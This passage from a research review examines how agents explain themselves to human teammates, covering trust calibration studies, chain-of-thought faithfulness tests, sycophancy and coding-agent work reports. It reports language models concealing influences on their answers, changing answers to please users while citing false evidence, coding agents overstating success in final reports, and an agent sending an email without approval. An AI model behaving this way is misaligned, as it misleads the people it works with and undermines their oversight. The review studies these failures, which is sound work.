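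The dissertation's figures suggest how people could know more without the team performing noticeably better. When the work was shared, each extra percentage point of correct answers was associated with 0.27 more points of performance on a 100-point scale. The explainable robot raised correct answers by about 15 percentage points over the silent one. If the knowledge caused the better performance, this increase would add about 4 points, which would be hard to detect with 18 people per robot. When the work was divided, correct answers rose by 29 percentage points, but each was associated with only 0.10 more points of performance, so the same calculation gives a gain of about 3 points.

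The questions also favoured the robots that talked. The silent robot never said which rooms it had searched, so people who worked with it had to guess or remember what they had seen. Some questions also changed between the two missions. One of the new ones asked which victims the robot couldn't carry, which even the silent robot revealed when it asked for help. This change may account for part of the rise from 18% to 56%.

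### Giving more explanation to people who fall behind

If novices and experts need different explanations, an agent could adjust its explanations to the person it works with. Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork*, with 60 people on another rescue mission. Whenever the robot found an obstacle or a victim, it suggested what to do and gave reasons. One version of the robot varied the amount of reasoning at random. The others gave more reasoning when they estimated that the person's trust, performance or workload had fallen.

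Teams whose robot adapted its explanations to performance scored 19.2 points on average, compared with 25.0 for teams with the random version. The gap is about the 6 points a team earns for rescuing one critically injured victim. Yet people were more satisfied with the adapted explanations, rating them 4.23 compared with 3.74. Verhagen and colleagues think the extra reading probably slowed people down, since the weakest players got the most text. In a mission of only eight minutes, a low score could bring more text, which takes more time to read and lowers the score further.

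Only 15 people worked with each robot, and the drop in score (p = 0.025) would not be significant after a standard correction for comparing three robots with the random version. Still, the drop is plausible, because the robot can't tell from the score why a player is behind. A player who misunderstands the robot needs more explanation, while one who is short of time needs less.

### What to measure

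These results depend on what each experiment counts as good performance. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers rely too much on asking people whether they liked or understood an explanation. They want evidence that it changed what people did, and propose three measures for teams:

| Measure | In the kitchen | What it can miss |
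|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Soups served | Whether the explanation helped, since a team can do well without one |
| Conflict between teammates | Collisions, duplicated errands and misunderstood messages | Time wasted by a cook who always waits for the other |
| Time taken | Seconds needed to serve a given number of soups | Small effects, because times vary a lot, and mistakes made in a hurry |

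Conflict is the measure closest to the problem that a teammate's explanation should solve. If the human and the agent both go for the plate, one has misread the other, even if they recover quickly enough to serve the same number of soups. Gyevnar and Towers acknowledge that conflict is hard to measure, and none of the experiments above uses it as the main measure of success. Overcooked would be a good place to start measuring it, because Fernandes and Sardinha's blocking trigger already detects when the human is in the agent's way. They could count how often this happens with and without explanations.

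Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that gets no explanation, to show how well people do without one. This group is necessary, but it doesn't identify which part of an explanation helped. If a team improves when the agent says "I'm getting an onion because you took the plate", the first half alone may have caused the improvement. A third group that hears only "I'm getting an onion" would show whether adding the reason helps, as Harbers and colleagues' comparison did for their agent's goals. Wang and colleagues' random arrows are another useful control, because they rule out the effect of having a display at all.

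Questionnaires can show whether people will want to work with an agent again, but they are a poor substitute for measuring how well the team performs. In Paleja and colleagues' study, both experts and novices rated the agent with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the agent without explanations. Wang and colleagues' participants gave the random predictions middling satisfaction ratings, since nobody had told them the predictions were random.

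Harbers and colleagues report a correlation of −0.55 between people's ratings of their team and its performance when the agent gave its goals. They take this to mean that people judged badly. But they measured performance in seconds, so lower is better. If they used those times in the calculation, higher-rated teams tended to be faster, which would mean that people judged fairly well.

### Why some teams gained and others didn't

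Expertise accounts for part of the pattern. The short phrases in *Minecraft* helped novices but not experts, and most of Fernandes and Sardinha's players were experienced gamers. The benefit probably depends on whether the person can already predict the agent, which isn't quite the same as being good at the game. Pandya and colleagues' landmark pictures stopped making a significant difference once people had practised the strategies, and Wang and colleagues' predictions didn't help in the kitchen where the division of work was obvious.

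Time pressure is a weaker explanation. It fits Luebbers and colleagues' treasure hunters, who had no time pressure and gained from short justifications. But players in the block-search game moved slowly on purpose, to leave time for messages, and learning the agent's goals still didn't help them. Wang and colleagues' arrows helped in a real-time game, although it ran at half the speed of Fernandes and Sardinha's. The speed of the game may matter less than how much attention an explanation takes. The arrows appeared in the kitchen, where players were already looking, while one of Fernandes and Sardinha's participants said they missed the text because they were watching the middle of the screen.

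The content of the explanation seems to matter most. In the experiments where teams improved, the explanation usually helped people decide what to do next. An arrow showed the human which way to step, and a comparison of two routes showed a treasure hunter which one to take. The goals in the block-search game rarely changed players' next moves, because they already knew where the agent was going and which block the team needed. This would also explain why Amitai and colleagues' teams did no better when people could see the agent's guess about them.

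Whether the agent responds to the human doesn't explain the gains well. Harbers and colleagues' agent changed its plans when its partner sent a message, but explanations still didn't make the team faster. Wang and colleagues' self-trained agent took little account of its partner, yet predicting its moves helped, which makes sense because a human who can see that the agent won't give way can give way instead. Responsiveness may matter more for whether people see the agent as a partner, as Fernandes and Sardinha's participants suggested.

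These experiments have hardly tested explanations of the agent's response to its partner. The kitchen agent could say that it was moving around the human, and Verhagen's robot could mention something the human had told it, but neither said what it thought the human was trying to do. Paleja and colleagues did display the agent's guess about this, but they displayed it continuously, even when it was right. An explanation like "I thought you were going to serve" is most likely to help when the guess is wrong and the human still has time to correct it. An average over a whole game could easily hide the benefit of a few such moments.

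## Do explanations lead people to trust the agent the right amount?

Explanations lead people to trust an agent the right amount only when they help people tell its good choices from its bad ones. In some experiments, explanations helped people tell the difference, and people rejected more of the agent's mistakes. In others, explanations mostly made people agree with the agent more often, including when it was wrong.

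*Calibrated trust* matches how reliable the agent is, so that people follow the agent when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers can measure *stated trust* by asking people how much they trust the agent, or *reliance* by recording whether people follow it. The two can differ a lot. For example, a cook with both hands full may leave the soup to an agent they don't trust. In Luebbers and colleagues' treasure-hunting study, participants followed the drones more often when the drones compared routes for them, but rated their trust in the drones lower.

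Knowing how often people follow an agent isn't enough either. Suppose the kitchen agent makes 100 recommendations and 80 of them are right. At first the human follows 80 of the 100, made up of 70 right ones and 10 wrong ones. Then the agent starts explaining itself, and the human follows 95. Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice both count as good decisions:

| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Good decisions | Bad decisions |
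|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| Extra agreement falls mostly on right advice | 80 | 5 | 85 | 15 |
| Extra agreement falls mostly on wrong advice | 75 | 0 | 75 | 25 |

Both explanations raise agreement to 95%, but on balance one prevents five bad decisions and the other causes five. The 15 extra recommendations the human accepts must include both right and wrong ones, because the human had rejected only ten of each.

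In the top row, the human follows 80% of the advice from an agent that is right 80% of the time. They still do no better than someone who follows all of it, because some of the advice they follow is wrong and some of the advice they reject is right.

### Catching an agent's bad plans

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a more transparent display helps people who direct unmanned military vehicles. For each mission, an agent offered two plans and recommended one. In three out of eight missions, the recommendation was wrong because of outside information such as the commander's intent.

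Everyone used three displays. One showed only the plans. Another added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage. The fullest display also showed what the agent was unsure about, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. These displays follow Chen and colleagues' levels of transparency. The first two columns below come from results in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department. The last column is calculated from those rates, for five right recommendations and three wrong ones.

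| Display | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Good decisions in eight missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 5.5 |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 6.4 |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 |

Adding the uncertainty to the display improved calibration. People rejected wrong plans more often, by 14 percentage points, while their acceptance of right plans changed little. They accepted about five in eight recommendations with every display, so a study that recorded only agreement would have found almost no effect. Bhaskara concludes that the uncertainty encouraged people to question the agent.

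People also said they trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with the one that showed only its plans. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time.

The conditions were favourable, though, because the display's supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, and people had received messages that could reveal the mistake. An agent that is wrong because it has misread the situation will also give wrong reasons.

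### When one more detail undoes the benefit

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studied complacency, which in its experiments meant accepting a recommendation that people should have rejected. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city while watching for threats and answering questions from their commanders. An agent called RoboLeader recommended 18 route changes over three missions, six of which were wrong. Messages from command contained the information needed to spot the wrong ones, but they arrived among messages meant for other units.

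Each experiment had three groups of 20 people, with new participants in the second. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog in the area. The third saw the recommendation, the reason and how long ago the fog report had come in. In the first experiment, the map showed events only on the convoy's current route. In the second, it also showed events on the route that RoboLeader suggested, and the reasons were longer.

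| | No reasons | Reasons | Reasons and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Stated trust (12–84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
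| Stated trust (12–84) | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

In the first experiment, people who were given no reasons accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions. Giving reasons cut this to about a fifth, without significantly increasing the number of right suggestions that people rejected. People probably knew what to look for once they had the reason. Someone who knows that RoboLeader made a suggestion to avoid fog can check whether command has said anything about fog.

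Adding the age of the report undid most of this improvement. The age was accurate and seems relevant, but RoboLeader didn't explain what to conclude from it, and it is hard to know whether a report of fog is still accurate after an hour. Wright and colleagues think this ambiguity encouraged people to go along with the agent. They also suggest that the extra information overwhelmed people, but neither workload ratings nor eye-tracking data differed significantly between the groups, so ambiguity seems the better explanation.

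Participants' trust ratings were a misleading guide to which display worked best. The group that caught the most mistakes reported the least trust in RoboLeader, significantly less than the group that saw the age of the report. A designer who relied on the questionnaire would have picked the display that showed the report's age, and people would have accepted more than twice as many bad routes.

In the second experiment, reasons made no significant difference. Even people who got no reasons accepted only 1.00 wrong suggestions on average, compared with 3.25 in the first experiment. But they also rejected 3.75 right ones, compared with 0.85, so they made slightly more mistakes in total. The fuller map seems to have made people warier of RoboLeader without making them better at judging it, though this compares two separate groups of people. If the researchers had counted only the wrong suggestions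 people accepted, the result would have looked like a clear success.

More information also caused trouble in *The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning* (Wright, Boyce and colleagues, 2015). People chose routes that had to leave a team of soldiers and a robot with enough fuel, battery power and energy on arrival. Those with the most information could also see how each route would affect these supplies by the end. They disagreed about which part of the display was most useful, and many preferred parts unsuitable for completing the mission.

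Across the five studies that Bhaskara reviewed, stated trust followed no consistent pattern. In Selkowitz and colleagues' study, trust rose when the display added predicted outcomes to the agent's reasons, but the gain was no longer significant once the display also showed uncertainty. In Mercado and colleagues' study, only the display with uncertainty raised trust. Bhaskara points out that none of the studies directly tested whether transparency gave people a more accurate mental model of the agent, although that is how transparency is supposed to calibrate trust.

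### Convincing explanations for bad advice

The reasons on these displays were short facts about vehicles, fog and fuel. A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any recommendation, which may make wrong recommendations harder for people to reject.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, tested this in the field experiment mentioned earlier, where 228 evaluators (72 experts and 156 community screeners) judged 48 early-stage innovations entered in an MIT Solve competition. Some judged the entries alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each one, and some also saw a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, people with an AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendation than those who judged alone, especially when it recommended rejection.

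A press report by Heather Wright (not the Wright of the convoy study) describes a newer version of the paper, in which recommendations without explanations improved people's decisions. Adding explanations made people follow the AI more often, but their decisions were no better than without the AI. They rejected more ideas that an independent panel of experts thought should have gone forward. The paper attributes this to people reading the persuasive text instead of checking for themselves, which led to fewer "productive overrides", where a person correctly goes against the AI.

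There is some doubt about how much the explanations harmed people's decisions. An earlier version of the research reported that both groups with an AI, the one that saw explanations and the one that didn't, outperformed people working alone. The study also used a panel's opinion to measure the quality of decisions, because nobody yet knew which innovations would succeed. Both versions reported that explanations made people follow the AI more, so that finding is more secure than the claim that explanations cancelled out the AI's benefit.

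Reasons helped people catch RoboLeader's mistakes but made these evaluators miss the AI's. One likely cause is that RoboLeader's reasons were easier to check. A convoy commander can compare "dense fog" with a message from command. An evaluator who reads that a health project lacks a convincing plan for growth has to study the application again to judge whether that is fair, and a well-written explanation makes this feel unnecessary.

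### Right advice for the wrong reason

An explanation can also do harm when the advice is right. *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) asked 160 people to identify the architectural styles of buildings. Participants got no help, an AI's advice without explanations, advice with correct explanations, or advice with incorrect ones. The study focused on cases where the AI named the right style but gave a false reason for it. Afterwards, participants identified styles on their own.

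People who had seen incorrect explanations did worse at the task once the AI was gone, and they gave worse accounts of how to tell the styles apart. Spitzer and colleagues call this a *misinformation effect*. The incorrect explanations also hurt performance while people still had the AI's help.

The same thing could easily happen in the kitchen. Suppose the agent tells the human to avoid the near pot because it is dirty, when it is broken. The human uses the far pot, as they should, and the soup cooks. In the next round they wash the near pot and put three onions in it, but the soup doesn't cook because the pot is broken.

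Measures of reliance would miss this mistake when it happened, because the human took good advice from the agent and the decision would count as a success. The damage appears only later, when the human acts on the reason without the advice. This matters more in a team than for a single decision, because teammates keep using what they have learned about each other and the task.

### The choice of measure changes the answer

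*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and found three ways to score the same decision.

The "traditional" view of reliance is based only on the advice and the person's final choice. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. The "appropriateness" view also includes the person's choice before seeing the advice, and covers only cases where either the advice or that first choice was right, but not both. The "dominance" view is based on whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the person. Ten studies used the traditional view, ten used appropriateness and two used dominance.

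Here is an invented set of 100 decisions, again with an AI that is right 80 times:

| First choice | AI's advice | Final choice | Decisions | Traditional view | Appropriateness view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 70 | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 5 | Appropriate | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
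| Right | Wrong | Right | 3 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7 | Over-reliance | Incorrect reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted |

On the traditional view, this person accepts right advice 94% of the time (75 cases out of 80), so under-reliance hardly seems to be a problem. But they would have chosen correctly without the AI in 70 of those 75 cases. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they changed their mind only half the time, which is the figure used in the appropriateness view. In terms of influence, the AI corrected five choices and spoiled seven, so the person would have done better without it.

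These figures are all correct, but reporting only the 94% would be misleading. The convoy and vehicle experiments are open to the same doubt because they recorded whether people accepted a plan, but not what they would have done without a recommendation. Some people who rejected a bad route may have spotted RoboLeader's mistake, while others may have preferred to stay on their current road.

Twenty of the 22 studies collected ratings, such as confidence, trust or mental effort, but Raees and Papangelis conclude that these ratings don't necessarily reveal whether people rely on the AI appropriately. For example, they note that people can express great trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

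The review also lists common kinds of explanation, such as similar examples or the features behind a prediction, as having no effect on appropriate reliance. Methods that made people think harder about the advice, or that offered a second opinion, had better results. Showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect either, which seems to conflict with Mercado and colleagues' results. Their display named what the agent was unsure about, which may help someone choosing a plan more than a general warning would.

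### From one-off advice to a shared task

Much of this evidence comes from people who make separate decisions with an AI's advice, so the results may not carry over to partners who work together, such as two cooks in one kitchen. Also, 20 of the 22 studies in the review used participants without relevant expertise.

Teammates often find out quickly whether the agent was right. If the human follows the agent to the far pot and the soup cooks, they see within seconds that the agent's choice worked. Someone who screens innovations may never learn whether a rejected idea was good. People in a team therefore have more chance to correct trust that starts out too high or too low. Raees and Papangelis point out that few studies follow people's reliance over time, so how quickly this happens is mostly unknown.

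Overruling the agent is harder in a shared task than when it only gives advice, because it acts without waiting for the person to decide. By the time the human finds a flaw in the kitchen agent's explanation, the onion may already be in the pot. The human may also have planned their own next move around the agent's, so a mistake they miss can spoil both partners' work rather than a single decision.

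The most important difference is that the displays and rationales in these experiments were about fog, vehicles or innovations, while a teammate that explains its response to a person is talking partly about that person. Someone who hears "I thought you were going to serve" knows immediately whether they were, so even a fluent agent will have trouble persuading them that they intended something they didn't. Such explanations may therefore be safer than a persuasive case for rejecting an innovation, but none of these experiments tested them.

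It is also harder to say when the agent is right, because its best choice depends on the human's. Researchers can't mark the agent's choices right or wrong in advance, and would have to judge each one by what the human was doing at the time. The appropriateness view is also hard to apply, because people in a real-time kitchen game don't state a first choice before the agent acts. Researchers could occasionally pause the game, ask the human what they are about to do, and then show the agent's explanation. This would interrupt the task, but it would show whether the explanation changed the human's mind for the better.

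### Does trust need transparency at all?

Many researchers who work on transparency displays assume that people have to see an agent's reasoning to trust it properly. As Bhaskara describes the argument, operators who can't tell why an agent made a decision may doubt its accuracy and lose trust in it. If they can see its reasons and plans, they will form a better mental model of it and rely on it when they should. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) supports this with user tests of two military displays. As the displays became more transparent, the teams performed better and people's trust became better calibrated.

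Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that trust doesn't require transparency and depends much more on familiarity. The argument starts from Malle and Ullman's finding that people who ask whether they can trust someone may be asking whether that person is reliable, capable, sincere or ethical. If a military system works as intended in every test and holds back whenever civilians might be at risk, Wood thinks people could reasonably judge it capable, reliable and even, in a loose sense, ethical, without knowing how it reaches its decisions. People also trust one another without seeing into each other's minds.

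Wood's model for this is a dog and its handler. The handler can't inspect the dog's reasoning, but after they have trained together for a long time, the handler can sense when the dog is likely to misbehave. Wood therefore wants people who work with opaque AI to think of themselves as handlers instead of users. A handler has to know the dog well enough to judge when to let it off the leash, and is responsible for what happens when they do.

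On this view, explanations help only if people already trust them, and they can even be counterproductive, since an agent that gives misleading explanations may lose more trust than one that gives none. Wood still accepts that explanations can reduce some of the risks of opaque systems and that technical knowledge helps a handler understand what is going on.

Some evidence supports putting experience first. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes a later study, led by Julia Wright, in which people saw a robot make a mistake. As the title suggests, insight into the robot's reasoning may matter less than whether it gets things right. Pandya and colleagues' strategy explanations also stopped making a significant difference once people had practised with the robot.

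Wood makes a good case that people can trust an agent whose workings they can't see, but this leaves open whether they will trust it the right amount. In one of Wood's own examples, pet owners often trust their animal more than an animal psychologist would, yet Wood concedes that they aren't always as good as the psychologist at predicting what it will do. Their trust seems to reflect affection more than an accurate sense of how the animal will behave.

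Experience is also a poor guide to rare failures. If the kitchen agent makes a serious mistake in one round out of 100, a human who plays 50 rounds with it has about a 60% chance of never seeing one. And unlike a dog's behavior, the agent's policy can change overnight with a software update, after which much of what the human has learned about it may no longer hold.

Experience and explanations are useful for different things. After fifty good rounds, the human knows that the agent is usually right, and perhaps in which situations it struggles, but not whether it is right this time. If the agent walks past the near pot, a human who knows it well will probably follow without asking. If the agent also says "The near pot is broken", and the human has just cooked a soup in that pot, they can stop the agent before it takes the onion to the wrong place.

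## Can a language-model agent's account of its own reasons be believed?

A language-model agent's account of its reasons is sometimes accurate, but its partner can't tell from the account alone whether it is. A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any action, including one it took for a different reason. If a language model runs the kitchen agent and the human asks why it went for the onion, it will give a plausible answer whether or not the human's move affected its choice.

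Many models also write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. Researchers have to test whether this text records how the model reached its answer, as it appears to.

### Planting a cue

The standard test gives the model a reason to change its answer and checks whether it admits using it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
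3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to B, since the cue probably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the model's written reasoning admits relying on the cue.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases and admitted relying on the cue in about 70% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and it also depended on the cue:

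| Cue | Switches in which the reasoning admitted the cue |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose B in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes the answer is B | 53.9% |
| A data tag attached to the question gives B as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects B | 77.7% |
| Someone got B from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The models were worst at reporting that they had followed an expert's opinion or tried to be consistent with themselves. This is a problem for teams because a partner's opinion is the kind of influence a teammate most needs to disclose.

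The figures depend heavily on what counts as an admission. For the table, another language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the cue. Young also used a method that accepted certain keywords as an admission, which gave a rate of 97.3% for the expert's opinion. A model that writes "The professor says B, but let me work it out" has mentioned the professor without admitting any influence.

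In 2025, a team at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen found much lower rates of admission in a similar test, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and attributes the higher figure to more explicit cues, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of an admission. So the two results don't show that models became more honest.

Some switches may also have happened by chance, because Young asked each question only once with each cue. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations for identical inputs, and that faithfulness tests should allow for this.

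A partner who reads only a model's replies may miss the admissions it does make, because they appear mostly in its reasoning. Using keywords, Young found a mention of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the replies. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and none of its replies.

### Predicting what the agent will do

Planted cues are convenient because the researcher knows what to look for, but they are a narrow test. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points with planted cues but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

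Karvonen and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict how the model will behave when the input changes. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that picks a random number, and said the result would be between 2 and 9 when it could be as high as 11. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", although they weren't a maximum and a minimum. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after an investigating program renamed the inputs "a" and "b". By this standard, "The names misled me" is a better explanation than "I made an arithmetic slip", because it would have helped someone predict the effect of renaming the inputs.

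The same counterfactual test can apply to the kitchen agent's explanations. "I went for the onion because you took the plate" implies that the agent would usually have done something else if the human had not taken the plate.

By this standard, models' explanations have some value. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that they help observers predict what a model will do on related inputs. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, and the models also improved on kinds of questions outside the training data. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words had weaker, mixed results. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve another model's predictions of its behaviour.

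### When the agent changes its answer to please its partner

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with someone to please them. Suppose the agent says the second pot needs an onion, and the human asks, "Are you sure?" The agent replies, "Looking again, I see that the pot is full," and goes for a plate. If the pot still needs an onion, the human's doubt probably made the agent change its mind, but the agent attributes the change to new evidence.

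This is a failure to explain a response to a partner, and it does more harm than an ordinary mistake because the human now thinks two teammates have independently checked the pot, when the agent has only repeated the human's doubt. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which studies models that interpret images, lists this behaviour, in which a model starts describing an image to fit the user's wrong belief, as one sign of sycophancy.

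Measurements of how often models change their answers when users challenge them vary widely. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Laban and colleagues that models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?". In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the same question changed 4% to 11% of answers. False claims by the user changed 15% to 34%, and models abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one in 13% to 27.5% of cases. The tests used different models and tasks, so the lower figures don't prove that sycophancy has declined.

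These rates show how often models give way but not whether they explain it honestly. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, compared models' reasoning with their answers. They asked the model Qwen3-32B 700 general-knowledge questions, then challenged each answer eight times without offering any new evidence. The model could either write out its reasoning first or answer directly:

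| | With reasoning | Without separate reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the model gave way | 12.0% | 30.1% |
| First wrong answers that came with text supporting the right one | 50.7% | 12.8% |

Reasoning made the model less likely to give way, but when it did, its reasoning still supported the original, correct answer about half the time. In one case, the user asked "Are you sure?" about where tonsil tissue is found. The model worked through the options again, concluded that the answer was C, and then answered D. The reasoning can't explain the answer D because it supports C. Li and colleagues tried replacing such answers with the one the reasoning supported, but this did more harm than good.

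In other cases, the reasoning changes along with the answer and hides the cause of the change. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examined 1,462 sentences that steered a small reasoning model towards a user's wrong suggestion. In 41% of them, the model built a plausible but incorrect argument, and in 22% it deferred to the suggestion. Someone reading the arguments would think the model had based its answer on the facts rather than on the user's suggestion.

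A sycophantic agent can also be honest about why it changed its answer. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) includes a conversation in which Claude 4.5 correctly identified Mars as the Red Planet. The user replied that most people disagreed, and the model switched to Venus, citing "the consensus you've mentioned". Switching was a bad decision, but the explanation was useful because it let the user see that the model had no evidence about planets to support the change.

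### When changing its mind is reasonable

An agent that never changed its mind would be a poor teammate too. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) measures how often a challenge corrects a wrong answer as well as how often it spoils a right one. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *c* the share of wrong answers that a challenge corrects, and *k* the share of right answers that it spoils. Challenging every answer helps if

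(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *k*, which means *a* < *c* ÷ (*c* + *k*).

Suppose that asking the kitchen agent "Are you sure?" corrects 30% of its wrong choices and spoils 10% of its right ones. Asking about every choice then does more harm than good if the agent is right more than 75% of the time. If it is right 80% of the time, asking about 100 choices corrects 6 and spoils 8. But a human who asks only when something looks wrong will usually challenge worse choices, so their questions may well help.

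Letting the model write a full reply before its final answer raised the correction rate by 6 to 31 percentage points and had much less effect on how often it dropped a right answer. Training a model simply to resist objections is riskier. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that it can also make the model less willing to accept good evidence.

A teammate's objection can be evidence. If the human is standing next to the pot and says it is full, the agent may be right to believe them. It should then say "You can see the pot better than I can", not "Looking again, I see that it's full". If it has learned nothing new but is willing to defer, it can say "I still think it needs an onion, but I'll get a plate." Either reply lets the human judge how much weight to give the agent's agreement.

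A designer can check which reason is true by testing the objection and the evidence separately. In some runs, the human asks "Are you sure?" and the pot stays as it was. In others, the human says nothing and the agent gets a clearer view of the pot. If the agent changes its mind mostly in the runs with the question, the objection is the cause, whatever the agent says about the pot.

Reading the chain of thought won't settle the matter, because visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers.

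### Agents that work for hours

A coding agent may work on shared software for hours while its human partner edits files, sends messages and approves changes. The partner rarely watches every step, so they often rely mainly on the agent's final report to learn what it did.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these reports with logs of the agents' actions, using public recordings of real developers' sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Leaving out most actions is sensible, since people don't want to read about every file the agent opened.

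Reports matched actions well when agents followed their plans. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of what it had done. In shared work, an agent may depart from its plan in response to its partner, and such departures are what the partner most needs to hear about. The comparison used only broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, so it shows that the reports suggested the wrong sequence of work, not that their individual claims were false.

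Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked individual claims in the same collection of sessions. Of 435 reports, 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. They also analysed 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success.

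One agent reported that its fix was "already on that PR". A PR, or pull request, is a set of proposed changes that the team reviews before merging them into the shared code. The team had merged this one more than an hour before the agent made the fix, so the merged code didn't include it. Another 12% of the claims gave faulty technical explanations. In one, the agent reported an audio component as the established cause of a program's silence when it was only a possible cause.

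Neither study tested how well agents explain their responses to a partner. For that, a report should say what the agent noticed, how it changed its plan, and what it did without asking. The invented messages below show what this might look like when a person and an agent are updating a shop's refund software:

| What the partner did | What the agent noticed | What it changed | What it did without asking |
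|---|---|---|---|
| Edited a file | "You raised the refund limit to $500 after I'd read the file." | "I kept your limit and rewrote two tests that assumed $200." | "I also updated the help page." |
| Interrupted | "You told me to stop after I'd renamed 12 of 30 files." | "I've paused the renaming." | "I finished the file I was on, so 13 have new names." |
| Approved a step | "You approved deleting three old files." | "I deleted them before running the tests." | "Nothing. I found a fourth old file and left it." |

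The first column of messages matters because an agent may be working from an old version of a file. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who build and use systems of several language-model agents. One wanted to know "at every moment, what does this agent know". Others wanted a log of what information the agents had fetched, which tools they had picked, and why. Some thought developers need this detail while other users need a summary, so an agent could give a short report with links to the log.

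An agent should report changes to the plan because a comment about one step can affect others. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, built a tool in which people and a language model edit a plan together. When the model rewrote the whole plan in response to a comment, it left 97% or more of the other steps unchanged, on average. Unrequested changes were rare, which makes them easy to overlook. The model could instead rewrite only the steps a person selected, but the revised plans then gave the right answer to maths problems less often (55% compared with 84%). The tool lists the steps that the model has added or removed, so a person can spot changes they didn't ask for.

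### Actions that nobody approved

People can object to what an agent does without permission even when it does the job well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) call this *delegation regret*. They had 20 computer science students use an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. In one, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing a preview. All 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the task. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written but still thought it should have waited for a review.

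Students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask first on a five-point scale. The average was 4.65 for the email and 2.40 for choosing the right file to submit for a grade, although the researchers considered the file task more serious. Students could check the file before submitting it but couldn't unsend the email. They also rated the email task the least successful of the five, so some of their unease may have been about the quality of the work.

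Reporting the email afterwards would have been too late, because the professor would already have it. A report would have helped in another task, where the agent made a schedule and also saved it as a file. The file surprised eight students, and one complained that the agent had "failed to mention" it. An agent should ask before it does something that other people will see and that it can't undo, and report smaller side effects when it finishes.

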